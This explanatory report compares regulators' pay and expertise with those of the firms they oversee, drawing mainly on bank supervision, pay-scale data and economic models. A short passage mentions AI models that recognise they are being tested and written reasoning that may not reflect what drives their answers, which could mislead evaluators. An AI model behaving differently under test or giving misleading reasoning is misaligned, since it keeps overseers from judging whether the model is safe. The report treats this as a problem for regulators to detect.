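# Pay and expertise gaps between regulators and the firms they regulate

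## What do regulators need to know, and what keeps them independent?

A regulator is a public body that limits what firms in an industry may do and checks that they comply. Banks, nuclear plants and drug makers answer to at least one, and governments are now setting up bodies to oversee the companies that develop artificial intelligence. Regulators usually face a pay gap, which means their staff could earn more at a regulated firm, counting bonuses and shares. Many also face an expertise gap, which means their staff have less relevant skill and knowledge than the firms' staff.

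People have long worried that a regulator that cannot afford good staff may end up relying on the industry's judgment. Lawmakers usually protect a regulator's independence with measures such as a secure budget or a ban on conflicts of interest, but these do not change what its staff know. That limitation would matter a great deal for an AI-run organization, where AI systems make most operating decisions and prepare most of what outsiders see. Such an organization could operate in ways its overseers do not understand, without bribing or threatening anyone.

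### Rules, supervision and enforcement

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* (2018) describes bank regulators' three main tools: writing rules, supervising banks to see whether they comply, and taking action against those that do not. Supervision here means continually examining individual firms, which requires different knowledge from writing rules.

Someone drafting a rule needs general knowledge of the industry, such as which activities cause harm, what firms can measure, and how they might get around a threshold. A public body that lacks this knowledge can hand part of the drafting to people who have it, as the European Union did with its AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of how the Act applies to AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, describes technical standards written by a committee drawn largely from industry and a code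 of practice that lets developers choose the safety measures they consider "appropriate" and justify the choice. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, and more than a thousand people and organizations took part, but the Act gives developers the leading role.

Supervisors need to know each firm individually. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains that no set of rules can anticipate every risk, so examiners also judge how well a bank manages the risks it takes. Hirtle and Kovner's research review, *Bank Supervision* (2020), similarly describes the role of supervisors, in theory, as both checking compliance and using "soft information", roughly the impressions and judgments that do not fit on a reporting form. Such information depends heavily on the person collecting it.

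To take enforcement action, regulators need evidence that will survive a challenge from the firm's lawyers. In August 2026 two US bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), finalized a rule, due to take effect on November 2, that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many of their orders. The rule also revises how examiners issue formal findings to a bank, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that a practice that has not yet done damage meets the definition only if it departs from accepted standards of prudent operation and is likely to harm the bank's finances materially, or poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.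 An examiner who wants to act before damage occurs therefore has to forecast it and defend the forecast.

### A bank examiner and an AI model evaluator

A bank examiner starts with the findings of earlier examinations and the call report, a standard form on which banks report their finances to regulators. Some of the work that follows is objective, such as checking whether the bank meets a numerical requirement, and the rest is interpretation. The Congressional Research Service describes the result as a set of ratings from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, plus a composite. An examiner can calculate a capital ratio from the call report but has to use judgment to rate the quality of management.

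Bank examination takes time to learn. The Federal Reserve's *Examiner Training and Commissioning* lists critical thinking, investigative skills and keeping pace with changes in the industry among the aims of its training. New FDIC examiners train for three years, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026), so an examiner who leaves after four years has worked for about one year fully trained.

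*Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 recruitment notice from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an evaluator's job. The institute studies the risks of advanced AI models and wants people who can "poke holes in safety claims". Evaluators design experiments on language models and build tests of whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. Some of the work uses interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity for problems that its behavior does not reveal. Evaluators may also review safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release, from the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

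Bank examiners have a standard form and rating scale, but AI evaluators are still developing theirs. The institute, for example, lists building a new benchmark among its sample projects. Its findings inform other people's decisions, whereas the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models and impose fines.

### What formal insulation blocks

In everyday speech independence is "almost a synonym for integrity, excellence, expertise, purity", as *Independence and Institutional Design* (2020) puts it. The legal idea is narrower. Formal insulation is the set of legal rules that shield a regulator from those it oversees. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), the international standard for bank supervisors, contains the usual parts:

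- a minimum term for the head of the agency, with removal only for reasons fixed in law and made public
- financing that does not undermine the agency's autonomy
- rules on conflicts of interest, with sanctions behind them
- legal protection for staff who act in good faith.

Each of these protections blocks one way a bank could influence its regulator. A fixed term makes it hard for a bank to get an awkward official dismissed through friends in government. Protected funding means a bank gains little by lobbying for cuts in the annual spending bills. The FDIC, for example, receives no congressional appropriation and is funded by deposit insurance premiums and the earnings from Treasury securities, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Budget for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Conflict-of-interest rules can stop examiners from owning shares in a bank they examine or negotiating a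 job with it. Protection from lawsuits removes the threat that a bank could ruin an official by suing.

Some agencies also rotate staff to reduce the risk that officials will adopt a bank's views after overseeing it for many years. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had policies to rotate the managers of large-bank cases every five years, while the FDIC had no such requirement, according to *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, an American Banker article on work by Congress's audit office.

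These protections for independence don't teach supervisors about banking, and some knowledge is lost when rotation moves officials away from a bank they have come to know. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision covers knowledge separately: enough staff with the right skills, salary scales that attract and retain them, training, technology, the ability to commission outside experts, and a regular check for missing skills. A supervisory agency could meet all the criteria on terms of office, removal and conflicts of interest and still fail the one on salaries.

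Metzger (2011) writes in *Designing Agency Independence* that how to structure an independent agency depends on "what we want the agency to be independent from". FDIC premiums, for instance, free the agency from the congressional budget process, but they come from banks. The banks cannot choose to withhold them, which limits the banks' leverage. Barkow's *Insulating Agencies*, one of the articles Metzger reviews, starts from the danger of capture, in which an interest group comes to dominate the agency. It criticizes the conventional legal approach for largely ignoring why legislators create independent agencies.

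In the United States, that conventional approach centered on protection from dismissal, much of which is now gone. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not prevent the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Members of dozens of similar commissions have probably lost their protection too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), although a second ruling on the same day preserved it for the governors of the Federal Reserve. The loss of protection sharply reduced the commissions' formal independence but did not change how much their staff knew.

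### Missing facts and missing understanding

An information gap exists when a firm knows facts that its regulator does not, and disclosure can close it. For example, the EU's AI Office cannot see from outside when a developer begins to train a model powerful enough to fall under the EU's strictest rules, so the AI Act requires the developer to notify the Office. Under the code of practice, the developer then supplies a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on that model. But the gap can reopen. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that a report may be accurate when filed and still miss how an AI agent later behaves in use.

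In a comprehension gap the regulator has the facts and cannot judge what they mean. Suppose the same developer hands over the full record of what its model wrote while reasoning through a set of safety tests, and the record looks harmless. The AI Security Institute has a team working on why that might mislead: models may recognize that they are under test, and their written reasoning may not reflect what actually drives their answers. Another thousand pages of the same record would not help. The regulator needs someone who can find out whether the record is trustworthy. (The developer's own staff may be unable to tell, in which case there is a comprehension gap with no expertise gap behind it. More often an expertise gap is the cause.)

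In 2023 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency's examinations did not always identify the risks in government-guaranteed loan programs. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that the FDIC had not adequately trained its examiners on those programs or shared information effectively, either internally or with outside bodies. The training failure is a comprehension problem, because an examiner can have the loan file and not know what to look for. The sharing failure looks more like an information gap, but it arose from the FDIC's own handling of information. Stronger powers to demand documents from banks would have done little to fix either problem.

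The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision already expects supervisors to have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records, so banking law can add little more access. But access is most useful to supervisors who know what to ask for, and poor understanding can leave them without information that the law was meant to give them.

### How governments set pay

Most white-collar employees of the US government are paid on the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades with ten steps each. Base pay in the top grade runs from $126,384 to $164,301 in 2026, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026), and the government adds a percentage that varies by locality. By law, the total may not exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate pay scale for senior officials. That level is $197,200, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) from OPM, the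 government's personnel office.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), whose rates match General Schedule pay for the Dallas area, shows the effect. Step 7 of grade 15 pays $193,005, and steps 8, 9 and 10 all pay $197,200. If the increments had stayed the same size, step 10 would have paid about $209,000.

The president adjusts the scale by executive order. This year's order, published in the Federal Register as *Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay* (2025), raised pay by 1.0 percent across the board and left locality percentages unchanged, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*. A uniform raise cannot keep up if banks suddenly double what they pay for one scarce skill, such as expertise in a new kind of risk.

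Some agencies have their own pay scales, though these do not always go higher. The Department of Commerce's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) replace the grades with broad bands, but the top band for administrative staff still ends at $197,200. To exceed the ceiling, an agency generally needs special pay authority, a law that lets it pay some or all of its staff outside the ordinary scale. Congress has granted this to the main financial regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI systems, instead adds a technical allowance to an ordinary base salary. At the most senior level, the allowance (£73,475) is larger than the base (£71,525).

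### From low pay to dependence

The argument for worrying about regulators' pay is that lower pay leads to staff who are less skilled or who leave sooner, that such staff oversee firms less well, and that weak oversight turns into dependence. A regulator is dependent when it cannot reach or defend a decision without analysis, tools or judgment from the firm it is deciding about. Each of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

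Pay is only one influence on whether a regulator can recruit and keep staff. The FDIC went from over 6,300 employees to just over 5,000 during 2025, a fall of 20 percent. The FDIC Office of Inspector General counts 593 people who took the government's deferred resignation offer, 289 who took early retirement or a buyout, and 481 who left in other ways, largely through ordinary attrition. About two-thirds of the loss came through programs designed to shrink the workforce, and matching the banks' salaries would probably not have prevented it. The agency's protected funding did not prevent it either, since the presidential hiring freeze still applied. Low pay also doesn't always drive good people away. The AI Security Institute advertises early access to unreleased models and direct influence on how governments handle AI, and some applicants will accept a lower salary for that.

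Oversight can weaken, or at least narrow, even when examiners are as skilled as before. The FDIC told its staff to narrow their examinations before the rule on unsafe practices was final, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule*. Even an expert examiner will find less when told to look at less. In the studies that Hirtle and Kovner review, more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking by banks, which suggests that the amount of supervision matters. This finding does not show how much examiners' skill matters, because an agency can add hours without adding expertise.

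The step from weak oversight to dependence is the least certain. A regulator that does not understand a line of business can ban it, impose crude safety margins, hire outside experts or leave it alone. Those may be bad choices, but none of them makes the regulator rely on the firm's judgment. Dependence begins when the regulator turns to the firm. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), which argues against writing new law for each new technology, cites scholarship suggesting that agencies do turn to industry experts, partly because they lack their own expertise.

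Dickinson also argues, more radically, that no agency could gather the knowledge needed to regulate a fast-moving technology, whatever it paid, because that knowledge is local, scattered and always changing. If that is right, closing the pay gap would leave much of regulators' dependence on firms in place. But Dickinson aims the argument mainly at lawmakers and agencies that write detailed rules for a whole industry. It applies less to an examiner with full access to one bank, who needs to understand only that bank.

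## How much less do financial regulators earn, and why does the gap persist?

Estimates of the pay gap in finance differ even on who earns more. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) found that top executives in US finance earned over 60 times as much as the highest-paid career regulators in 2005. *Banking Salaries* (2014), a summary of a report by Paul Kupiec of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says that federal bank regulators' staff earn on average more than 2.7 times as much as bank employees. Both figures can be right, because the first compares the top earners and the second compares averages across all staff. Neither measures how much more a regulator's own examiners, lawyers and economists could earn at a regulated firm, which one would want to know to judge whether low pay deprives the regulator of expertise.

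### Pay in finance since 1909

Philippon and Reshef compared average full-time pay in finance (banks, insurers, securities firms and investment funds) with average pay in the rest of the nonfarm private sector. Their wage data come from the government's industry accounts from 1929 onward and from two historical studies for earlier years. They also used census and survey data to track the share of workers in each sector with more than a high school education.

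From 1909 to 1933, finance workers earned over 50 percent more than other workers on average. Most of that premium disappeared by 1950 and nearly all of it by 1980, but it then returned and reached 70 percent in 2006. Education explains some of the rise, since finance was hiring more educated people. Philippon and Reshef accounted for this by estimating what finance workers would have earned if their education had been rewarded as it was in the wider labor market. Actual pay stayed close to that estimate from 1950 to about 1990, but by 2006 it was 50 percent higher. Top executives in finance earned 250 percent more than executives elsewhere by 2005, although that figure comes from a sample with only seven finance firms.

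A regulator could compete without matching the full 50 percent premium. Pay in finance had become less predictable, and more of it came late in a career, so a cautious worker would value it at less than its average. Philippon and Reshef calculate that the premium was worth 20 to 30 percent to a moderately cautious worker. Regulators' steadier pay makes up part of the difference.

Philippon and Reshef attribute much of the U shape to regulation. Skilled workers left finance after the laws of the 1930s restricted what banks could do, and they returned as governments lifted limits on branches, interest rates and combining different kinds of financial business. If this explanation is right, looser rules make it more expensive for regulators to hire the people they need.

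As a test of its theory, the paper predicted that the unexplained premium would disappear within five to ten years if governments effectively implemented the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In New York City's securities industry, at least, relative pay has not fallen over the past decade. *A fresh look at who's gaining, losing ground* (Pinder, 2026) reports average pay there of $387,960 in 2015 and $561,770 in 2025, about 4.35 times the city's private-sector average in both years. These figures cover one part of finance in one city and are not adjusted for education. Even if they are typical, the reforms may have been too weak to test the theory.

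Philippon and Reshef discuss regulators' pay only in their conclusion, where they compare executive pay in finance with the highest salaries of regulators who were not political appointees. The executives earned 10 times as much in 1980 and over 60 times as much in 2005, or 40 times excluding bonuses. Philippon and Reshef conclude that the wage premium made it "impossible for regulators to attract and retain highly skilled financial workers" and offer this as a potential explanation for regulatory failures.

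The paper has data on pay but none on regulators' education, experience or ability, so its claim that they lack skill is an inference. For regulators' pay, it uses the salary of the Senior Executive Service, the government's senior career managers. That salary is a poor guide to pay at the banking agencies, which have had authority to set their own pay since 1989. The paper's ratio compares it with the earnings of people who ran companies such as Citigroup. Few of them would have considered working as a bank examiner, so the ratio is of little use for estimating the pay needed to keep a good analyst several levels below senior management.

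### The two-to-one estimate

Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, estimates in *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* that people in more ordinary financial industry jobs earn about twice as much as their regulators once bonuses are included. According to government surveys that Schwarcz cites, federal employees in general earn about 25 percent less than private employees in similar jobs, so the gap in finance would be unusually large.

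The Regulatory Review's *The Effect of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* gives the figures behind the estimate. Entry-level FDIC employees earned $51,630 on average, while the median for entry-level investment bankers was $90,560. Pay for the agency's senior policy analysts started at $145,757, compared with $160,900 for high-level financial managers, only about 10 percent more. Schwarcz then adds the average Wall Street bonus for 2010, $139,940, which brings the managers' pay to $300,840.

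The bonus therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap at the senior level. Schwarcz is right to count bonuses, but this bonus is a Wall Street average, and a financial manager at a regional bank might receive far less. The two-to-one figure is more plausible for a regulator who could get a job at a securities firm than for one who could realistically move only to a small lender.

Bonuses have grown since then. Butcher (2026), in *It's been a good year for finding financial services jobs paying $562k*, reports that the average bonus in New York's securities industry was $247,000 in 2025. That bonus alone exceeds the General Schedule's salary ceiling of $197,200. Actual pay is higher, because the state's estimate of bonuses leaves out stock options and other deferred pay, according to Axios' *Wall Street bonus bonanza* (2026).

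Schwarcz argues that the pay gap matters because it leaves regulators understanding less than the firms they regulate, which the article calls an information asymmetry. But Schwarcz acknowledges that higher pay would not eliminate this asymmetry, since rating agencies and the largest institutional investors also missed or discounted warning signs before the 2008 crisis, even though they were not bound by government pay scales.

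### Do bank regulators earn more than bankers?

Kupiec argued in 2014 that federal bank regulators were overpaid. The average bank employee received $69,266 in 2012, including bonuses and benefits, while average compensation exceeded $190,000 at the OCC, the FDIC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending. In his view, Congress let the agencies set their own pay so that they could attract experienced supervisors, but they used that freedom to raise everyone's pay, and banks' shareholders and customers ultimately bore the cost.

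*Are banking industry regulators actually overpaid?* (2014), a ThinkAdvisor commentary, replied to Kupiec that Goldman Sachs paid its 32,900 employees an average of $383,000, twice his $190,000 average for regulators, and that Morgan Stanley paid an average of $291,000. It also disputed the $190,000 figure. Its own calculation from the agencies' budgets came out close to JPMorgan's average of about $122,000, which includes tellers. Some of the difference between the two estimates for regulators may come from benefits, which Kupiec's figures include.

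Current data on financial examiners, who may work for governments or firms, support Kupiec up to a point. In May 2025 the median federal examiner earned $151,360, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Examiners*. The median was $124,380 at securities firms and $80,240 at banks and other lenders. It was $85,610 in state governments, so a state regulator may have trouble competing with a federal one for staff, even without competing offers from banks.

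These medians are not adjusted for experience or location, and examiners who leave government may take a different kind of job at a bank. An examiner who understands how a bank prices derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset, such as a bond or a currency) could move into risk management or trading. Bonuses also complicate the comparison. InvestmentNews' *Good work* reported that employees of FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, earned double the industry's mean wage of $100,180, but noted that staff at large firms get much of their pay in year-end bonuses.

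| Who is compared | Regulator | Industry | Industry pay ÷ regulator pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employee, with benefits, 2012 (Kupiec) | over $190,000 | $69,266 | under 0.4 |
| Median financial examiner, federal government and lenders, 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | $151,360 | $80,240 | 0.5 |
| Median financial examiner, federal government and securities firms, 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | $151,360 | $124,380 | 0.8 |
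| Senior staff, without bonuses (The Regulatory Review) | $145,757 | $160,900 | 1.1 |
| Entry-level staff, without bonuses (The Regulatory Review) | $51,630 | $90,560 | 1.8 |
| Senior staff, with the average Wall Street bonus (The Regulatory Review) | $145,757 | $300,840 | 2.1 |
| Top executives and top career regulators, 2005 (Philippon and Reshef) | Senior Executive Service salary | executive pay | over 60 |

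Regulators' pay compares well with industry figures that include tellers and routine compliance staff, but poorly with figures for investment bankers or executives. An agency secretary or an examiner of small lenders may face no pay gap, while a derivatives specialist may face a very large one.

Kupiec's findings fit this pattern. The agencies' pay advantage was smallest in jobs that require substantial education or experience, such as attorneys and economists who know banking. Kupiec wanted to cut agency salaries in general, with exceptions for specialized skills. Schwarcz wanted to raise regulators' pay, but the two could agree that agencies have the most reason to spend on specialists.

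### Why an agency might choose less skilled staff

An agency that sets its own salaries could pay its specialists much more. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) presents a model in which doing so would often be a mistake.

In the model, people have either high or low skill and choose to work for a bank or a regulator. Skill is the probability of succeeding at a task, and it raises output in the same proportion in both jobs. Banks compete for staff until they pay each person's full value. Regulatory work has an extra attraction, such as public service or useful training, which is worth the same amount of money to everyone. The regulator has a fixed budget and tries to complete as many successful investigations as it can.

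To illustrate the model, Bond and Glode suppose that a high-skill worker adds $600,000 of value to a bank and a low-skill worker adds $300,000. Either would accept $150,000 less to work for a regulator. The agency therefore has to pay three times as much for a high-skill worker ($450,000) as for a low-skill one ($150,000), although the high-skill worker produces only twice as much.

Suppose the agency has $900,000, low-skill investigators complete 10 investigations a year, and high-skill investigators complete 20. It can hire two high-skill people and complete 40 investigations, or six low-skill people and complete 60. If its budget doubles, it can complete 80 with high-skill staff or 120 with low-skill staff, so it would spend the extra money on more low-skill staff.

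The reason is that a fixed discount matters more on a lower price. Taking $150,000 off halves the cost of a low-skill worker but cuts the cost of a high-skill worker by only a quarter. In general, let *v* be a low-skill worker's value to a bank, *kv* a high-skill worker's value, with *k* greater than 1, and *b* the pay cut that both accept. The agency then pays *v* − *b* for one and *kv* − *b* for the other. Whenever *b* is positive and smaller than *v*,

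(*kv* − *b*) / (*v* − *b*) > *k*.

The high-skill worker's pay is thus more than *k* times the low-skill worker's, for only *k* times the output.

If budgets were large enough for regulators to hire every low-skill worker, they would start hiring high-skill workers at $450,000 each. Competition between agencies would then raise low-skill pay to $225,000, where both kinds of worker produce the same output per dollar. Until then, an agency can have a generous budget and sensible management and still have an expertise gap.

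The example also shows how comparing salaries can exaggerate the pay gap. The agency's staff earn $150,000 and the best bankers earn $600,000, a ratio of four to one. But the agency's staff could have earned only $300,000 at a bank, so their own pay gap is two to one. The rest of the difference reflects the bankers' greater skill. The comparisons by Schwarcz and by Philippon and Reshef cannot separate the pay gap from the difference in skill.

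Financial booms make it harder for regulators to hire. If the value of both kinds of worker to banks doubled while the accepted pay cut stayed at $150,000, low-skill staff would cost the agency $450,000 each, and its $900,000 would hire two instead of six. An agency that also employed high-skill people would lose them first. Bond and Glode cite a 2010 Financial Times report that resignations had doubled at the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, as banks resumed hiring. The government had also just announced plans to break up the authority, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the banks' offers.

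### How much depends on the assumptions

Bond and Glode start from the "widely-held perception" that regulators are less skilled than bankers. They support it with a remark in *The Economist* and pay data from Philippon and Reshef, who inferred skill from pay. Their model can explain an expertise gap, but it is not independent evidence that one exists.

The assumption that people will accept less money for regulatory work is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Studies have found public-service motivation in many government jobs, but Bond and Glode knew of no systematic evidence of it among financial regulators. They relied on comments such as one from a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who said colleagues "could be making a lot more money doing something else". Schwarcz doubts that such motivation could outweigh a two-to-one difference in pay, partly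 because people drawn to finance probably care more than most about income. If nobody accepted a pay cut, the agency would have to pay the two kinds of worker $600,000 and $300,000, and they would be equally good value.

The result also depends on the pay cut being the same dollar amount for everyone. If both kinds of worker gave up a quarter of their bank pay, the agency would pay $450,000 and $225,000 and again have no reason to prefer either. If high-skill workers cared enough about public service to give up $350,000, they would cost $250,000 each and be the better bargain. Bond and Glode allow for regulators who get satisfaction from each successful investigation, which gives high-skill workers a larger benefit. Their result still holds if a large enough part of the benefit is the same for everyone and the satisfaction from each success is not too great.

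In the model, bank jobs also have an extra attraction, the chance to profit from misconduct. The result holds only if this chance is worth less than the attractions of regulation. If it is worth more, the overseers are the more skilled group. Bond and Glode suggest police forces and criminal organizations as a possible example.

The most doubtful assumption for the supervision of complex firms is that several low-skill workers can replace one high-skill worker. Suppose a bank holds derivatives that only an expert can value, however many other staff work on them. An agency that spent its $900,000 budget on six low-skill investigators could complete many ordinary investigations but make no progress on the derivatives. It would do better to spend $450,000 on one expert and the rest on three low-skill investigators. An agency with only $300,000 could not afford the expert, so a bigger budget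 would buy better staff as well as more of them. Bond and Glode acknowledge that their results need some substitution between skill levels. Without it, the work determines the mix of skills an agency needs.

Adding staff helps regulators with some kinds of work more than others. Ten examiners can calculate ten times as many capital ratios as one, and Schwarcz notes that enforcement depends as much on the number of staff as on their quality. But if an agency's examiners cannot follow a bank's pricing model, hiring more with the same skills may not help the agency understand it at all.

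In the model, the agency adds to the problem by trying to maximize the number of successful investigations, whatever their importance. If a single undetected weakness at a large bank could do more damage than a hundred minor violations, such an agency would employ too few experts. Real agencies may make the same mistake if they judge themselves by the number of cases they close.

Pay ceilings also matter more when experts are irreplaceable. Bond and Glode argue that political limits on pay may make no practical difference, because an agency without them would choose low-skill staff anyway. In their example, an agency under the General Schedule's ceiling could afford the $150,000 generalist but, without special pay authority, could not offer $450,000 to the only person able to value the derivatives.

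Even with that authority, an agency might not close the gap. Schwarcz expects that firms would match or exceed any public raise that drew away significant talent, as long as finance remained highly profitable. Singapore pays its financial regulators at least as much as comparable private employees, but Schwarcz suspects that its success may depend on local conditions. Bond and Glode's model gives a reason to doubt that firms would raise their offers, because banks in the model already pay each person's full value and would lose money by paying more. Schwarcz's prediction holds only if firms earn more from their best people than they pay them, or gain something from keeping them out of government.

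### A wage experiment in Mexico

The comparisons above can't show whether higher pay would get a regulator better applicants, because agencies that pay differently also differ in other ways. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a case in which the wage offered was set at random. In 2011 the Mexican government was recruiting 350 community development agents to identify and help fix gaps in public services in poor and often violent areas.

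The program advertised the jobs at 106 recruitment sites, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. It offered a wage of 5,000 pesos a month, about $500 at the time, at 65 randomly chosen sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and commitment to public service. The program then made job offers to randomly chosen eligible applicants, which allowed the researchers to study who accepted.

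The higher wage attracted more able applicants. Those at the higher-wage sites scored a modest 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher on motivation for public service, by 0.09 standard deviations, which is evidence against the concern that better government pay attracts people who care only about money. The higher wage also raised the share of job offers accepted by 15.1 percentage points, from 42.9 percent at the lower wage.

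These findings are compatible with Bond and Glode's model, in which an agency that offered $450,000 would also attract highly skilled people, but their extra skill would not be worth the extra pay. Testing that claim would require comparing the extra output with the extra pay, and Dal Bó and colleagues did not study how well people performed once hired. The finding on motivation fits the model less well. The basic model assumes that everyone would accept the same pay cut to work in public service, but more able people may accept a larger one if they are also somewhat more drawn to that work. A small difference on a motivation index cannot show how much pay they would give up.

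The Mexican jobs also differ from financial supervision in ways that limit the comparison. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, so the higher offer was above their usual pay and the lower one was not far below it. The program was not competing with an industry that could respond with bonuses. It tested general intelligence, which examiners need, but an intelligent recruit may still know nothing about derivatives.

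The higher of the two Mexican wages was one third more than the lower. A raise of that size would take the median federal financial examiner from $151,360 to about $202,000, widening the lead over examiners at securities firms. That salary would still be less than the average securities bonus in New York, so the raise's effect on recruitment would probably depend on whether the agency's applicants could get the jobs that pay such bonuses or only examiner jobs at securities firms.

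## What have special pay rules for regulators achieved?

Federal financial examiners earn more than examiners at banks or securities firms, partly because Congress let their agencies leave the General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale. The main law is the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which Congress passed after hundreds of savings and loan associations, which specialized in home mortgages, had failed. FIRREA and the laws that extended it allowed regulators to pay well above the General Schedule but did not tie their pay to the industry's. When agencies later began to base raises on performance, partly to keep their best staff, more people left.

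### The 1989 exception

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which then oversaw savings and loans, first tried to escape the federal pay ceiling on its own. It set up separate bodies, including an office for supervision, and treated their staff as exempt. This let it build up its examination staff, partly by hiring examiners away from other banking agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exemptions to Federal Pay Limit Called Illegal*. Analysts partly blamed the industry's troubles on the fact that the board had been unable to pay enough for experienced examiners in the early 1980s. In September 1988, Congress's audit office decided that the staff of three of these bodies were federal employees and that the board had improperly exempted them (GAO 1988).

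Congress made such exemptions lawful the next year. GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) describes the pay rules as meant to help agencies recruit and keep the staff they needed and to keep them from competing with each other for the same people. FIRREA therefore required six agencies, including the FDIC and the OCC, to inform each other and Congress about their pay and benefits and to "seek to maintain comparability". Five of the six also had to seek comparability with the Federal Reserve Board, which shares information about its pay but is not itself required to seek comparability.

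In 2002 Congress extended special pay rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets. Both agencies must try to keep their pay comparable to that of the bank regulators, which have no such duty toward them.

All these laws use other regulators' pay as the benchmark. If every agency paid $150,000 for a specialist who could earn $300,000 at a bank, they would all comply with the law despite the pay gap. Agencies may consider private pay, and some of their pay surveys have included private employers, but the duty of comparability does not require them to match it. If one agency raises its pay, the others have a reason to follow, whether or not they have trouble recruiting. This may help explain the across-the-board raises that Kupiec criticized.

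The change could still be large for an agency that had been on the General Schedule. Before the CFTC introduced its own pay scale in 2003, it paid about 25 percent less than the FIRREA agencies. It then raised base pay by 20 percent for all eligible employees.

### What GAO found in 1991 and 2007

Congress did not define comparability, so it is hard to tell when agencies have failed to achieve it. GAO's *Pay and Benefits* (1991) compared four banking agencies two years after FIRREA. Attorneys, examiners and secretaries earned different amounts at different agencies, and the agencies added different allowances for location and performance. GAO concluded that these differences did not necessarily show a lack of comparability.

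The agencies' pay still differed in 2007. The FDIC tried to keep its pay ranges within 10 percent of the average at the FIRREA agencies, while the Farm Credit Administration aimed to match the average that other regulators paid. In San Francisco, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had replaced the Home Loan Bank Board as the savings and loan regulator, added 46.7 percent to base pay for local labor costs, and the OCC added 28 percent. Officials told GAO that they were not trying to offer identical packages.

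GAO also found that very few employees moved from one financial regulator to another. From 1990 to 2006, 15,627 employees resigned from nine financial regulators or moved to another federal agency. That count excludes retirements and the Federal Reserve. Of these employees, 86 percent resigned from the federal government. The number who moved to another financial regulator peaked at 97 in 1991, out of a workforce of 19,796, and was 16 out of 15,400 in 1997.

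GAO suggested that the low numbers of staff moving between regulators might show that the comparability rules were working. But few people moved in the 1990s either, and the SEC and the CFTC had no such rules until 2002. If pay differences were enough to make staff switch agencies, some of the CFTC's lawyers and economists should have left for the better-paid bank regulators. Perhaps their skills did not transfer easily, or perhaps the total was too small to reveal a few such moves.

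The figures are even less informative about competition with industry, because federal personnel records do not show where people go when they leave government and none of the nine agencies tracked it. Officials said private employers were their main competitors. The share of staff who left fell over the period, which is some evidence that the agencies were not becoming less competitive, but GAO did not try to separate the effect of pay from other causes.

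Regulators with the authority to pay more also need the money to use it. The SEC did not complete performance ratings for its senior officers in 2005 because it had no funds for bonuses. In a follow-up, GAO noted that declining budgets had kept the SEC from making distinctions in pay for three years, so essentially everyone who met expectations received the same percentage raise.

### Performance pay and departures

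Most employees on the General Schedule move up the steps of their grade almost automatically. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2025), in *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, studied nine financial agencies that replaced these raises with ones based on performance ratings. The OCC, exempt from the General Schedule since 1974, was the first to switch, in 1981. The SEC followed in 2002, the FDIC in 2003 and the CFTC in 2006. The agencies wanted to reward good work, widen the pay gap between strong and average performers, and retain people whom banks might otherwise hire.

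The researchers used payroll records for more than 30,000 regulators, which BuzzFeed News had obtained through a freedom of information request. They followed each agency's staff from three years before its reform to three years after and compared them with staff at agencies that had not yet made the change. This method, called difference-in-differences, calculates

effect = (change at the reforming agency) − (change at the comparison agencies).

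If departures rose from 8 to 13 per 100 employees at the reforming agency and from 8 to 9 at the others, the estimated effect would be 4 extra departures per 100 employees. Chen and colleagues use a "stacked" version of this method, which makes a separate comparison for each reform and then pools them. This largely avoids using agencies that have already reformed as the comparison group. They also compared people in the same occupation and year, so a general boom in the market for lawyers would not distort the result.

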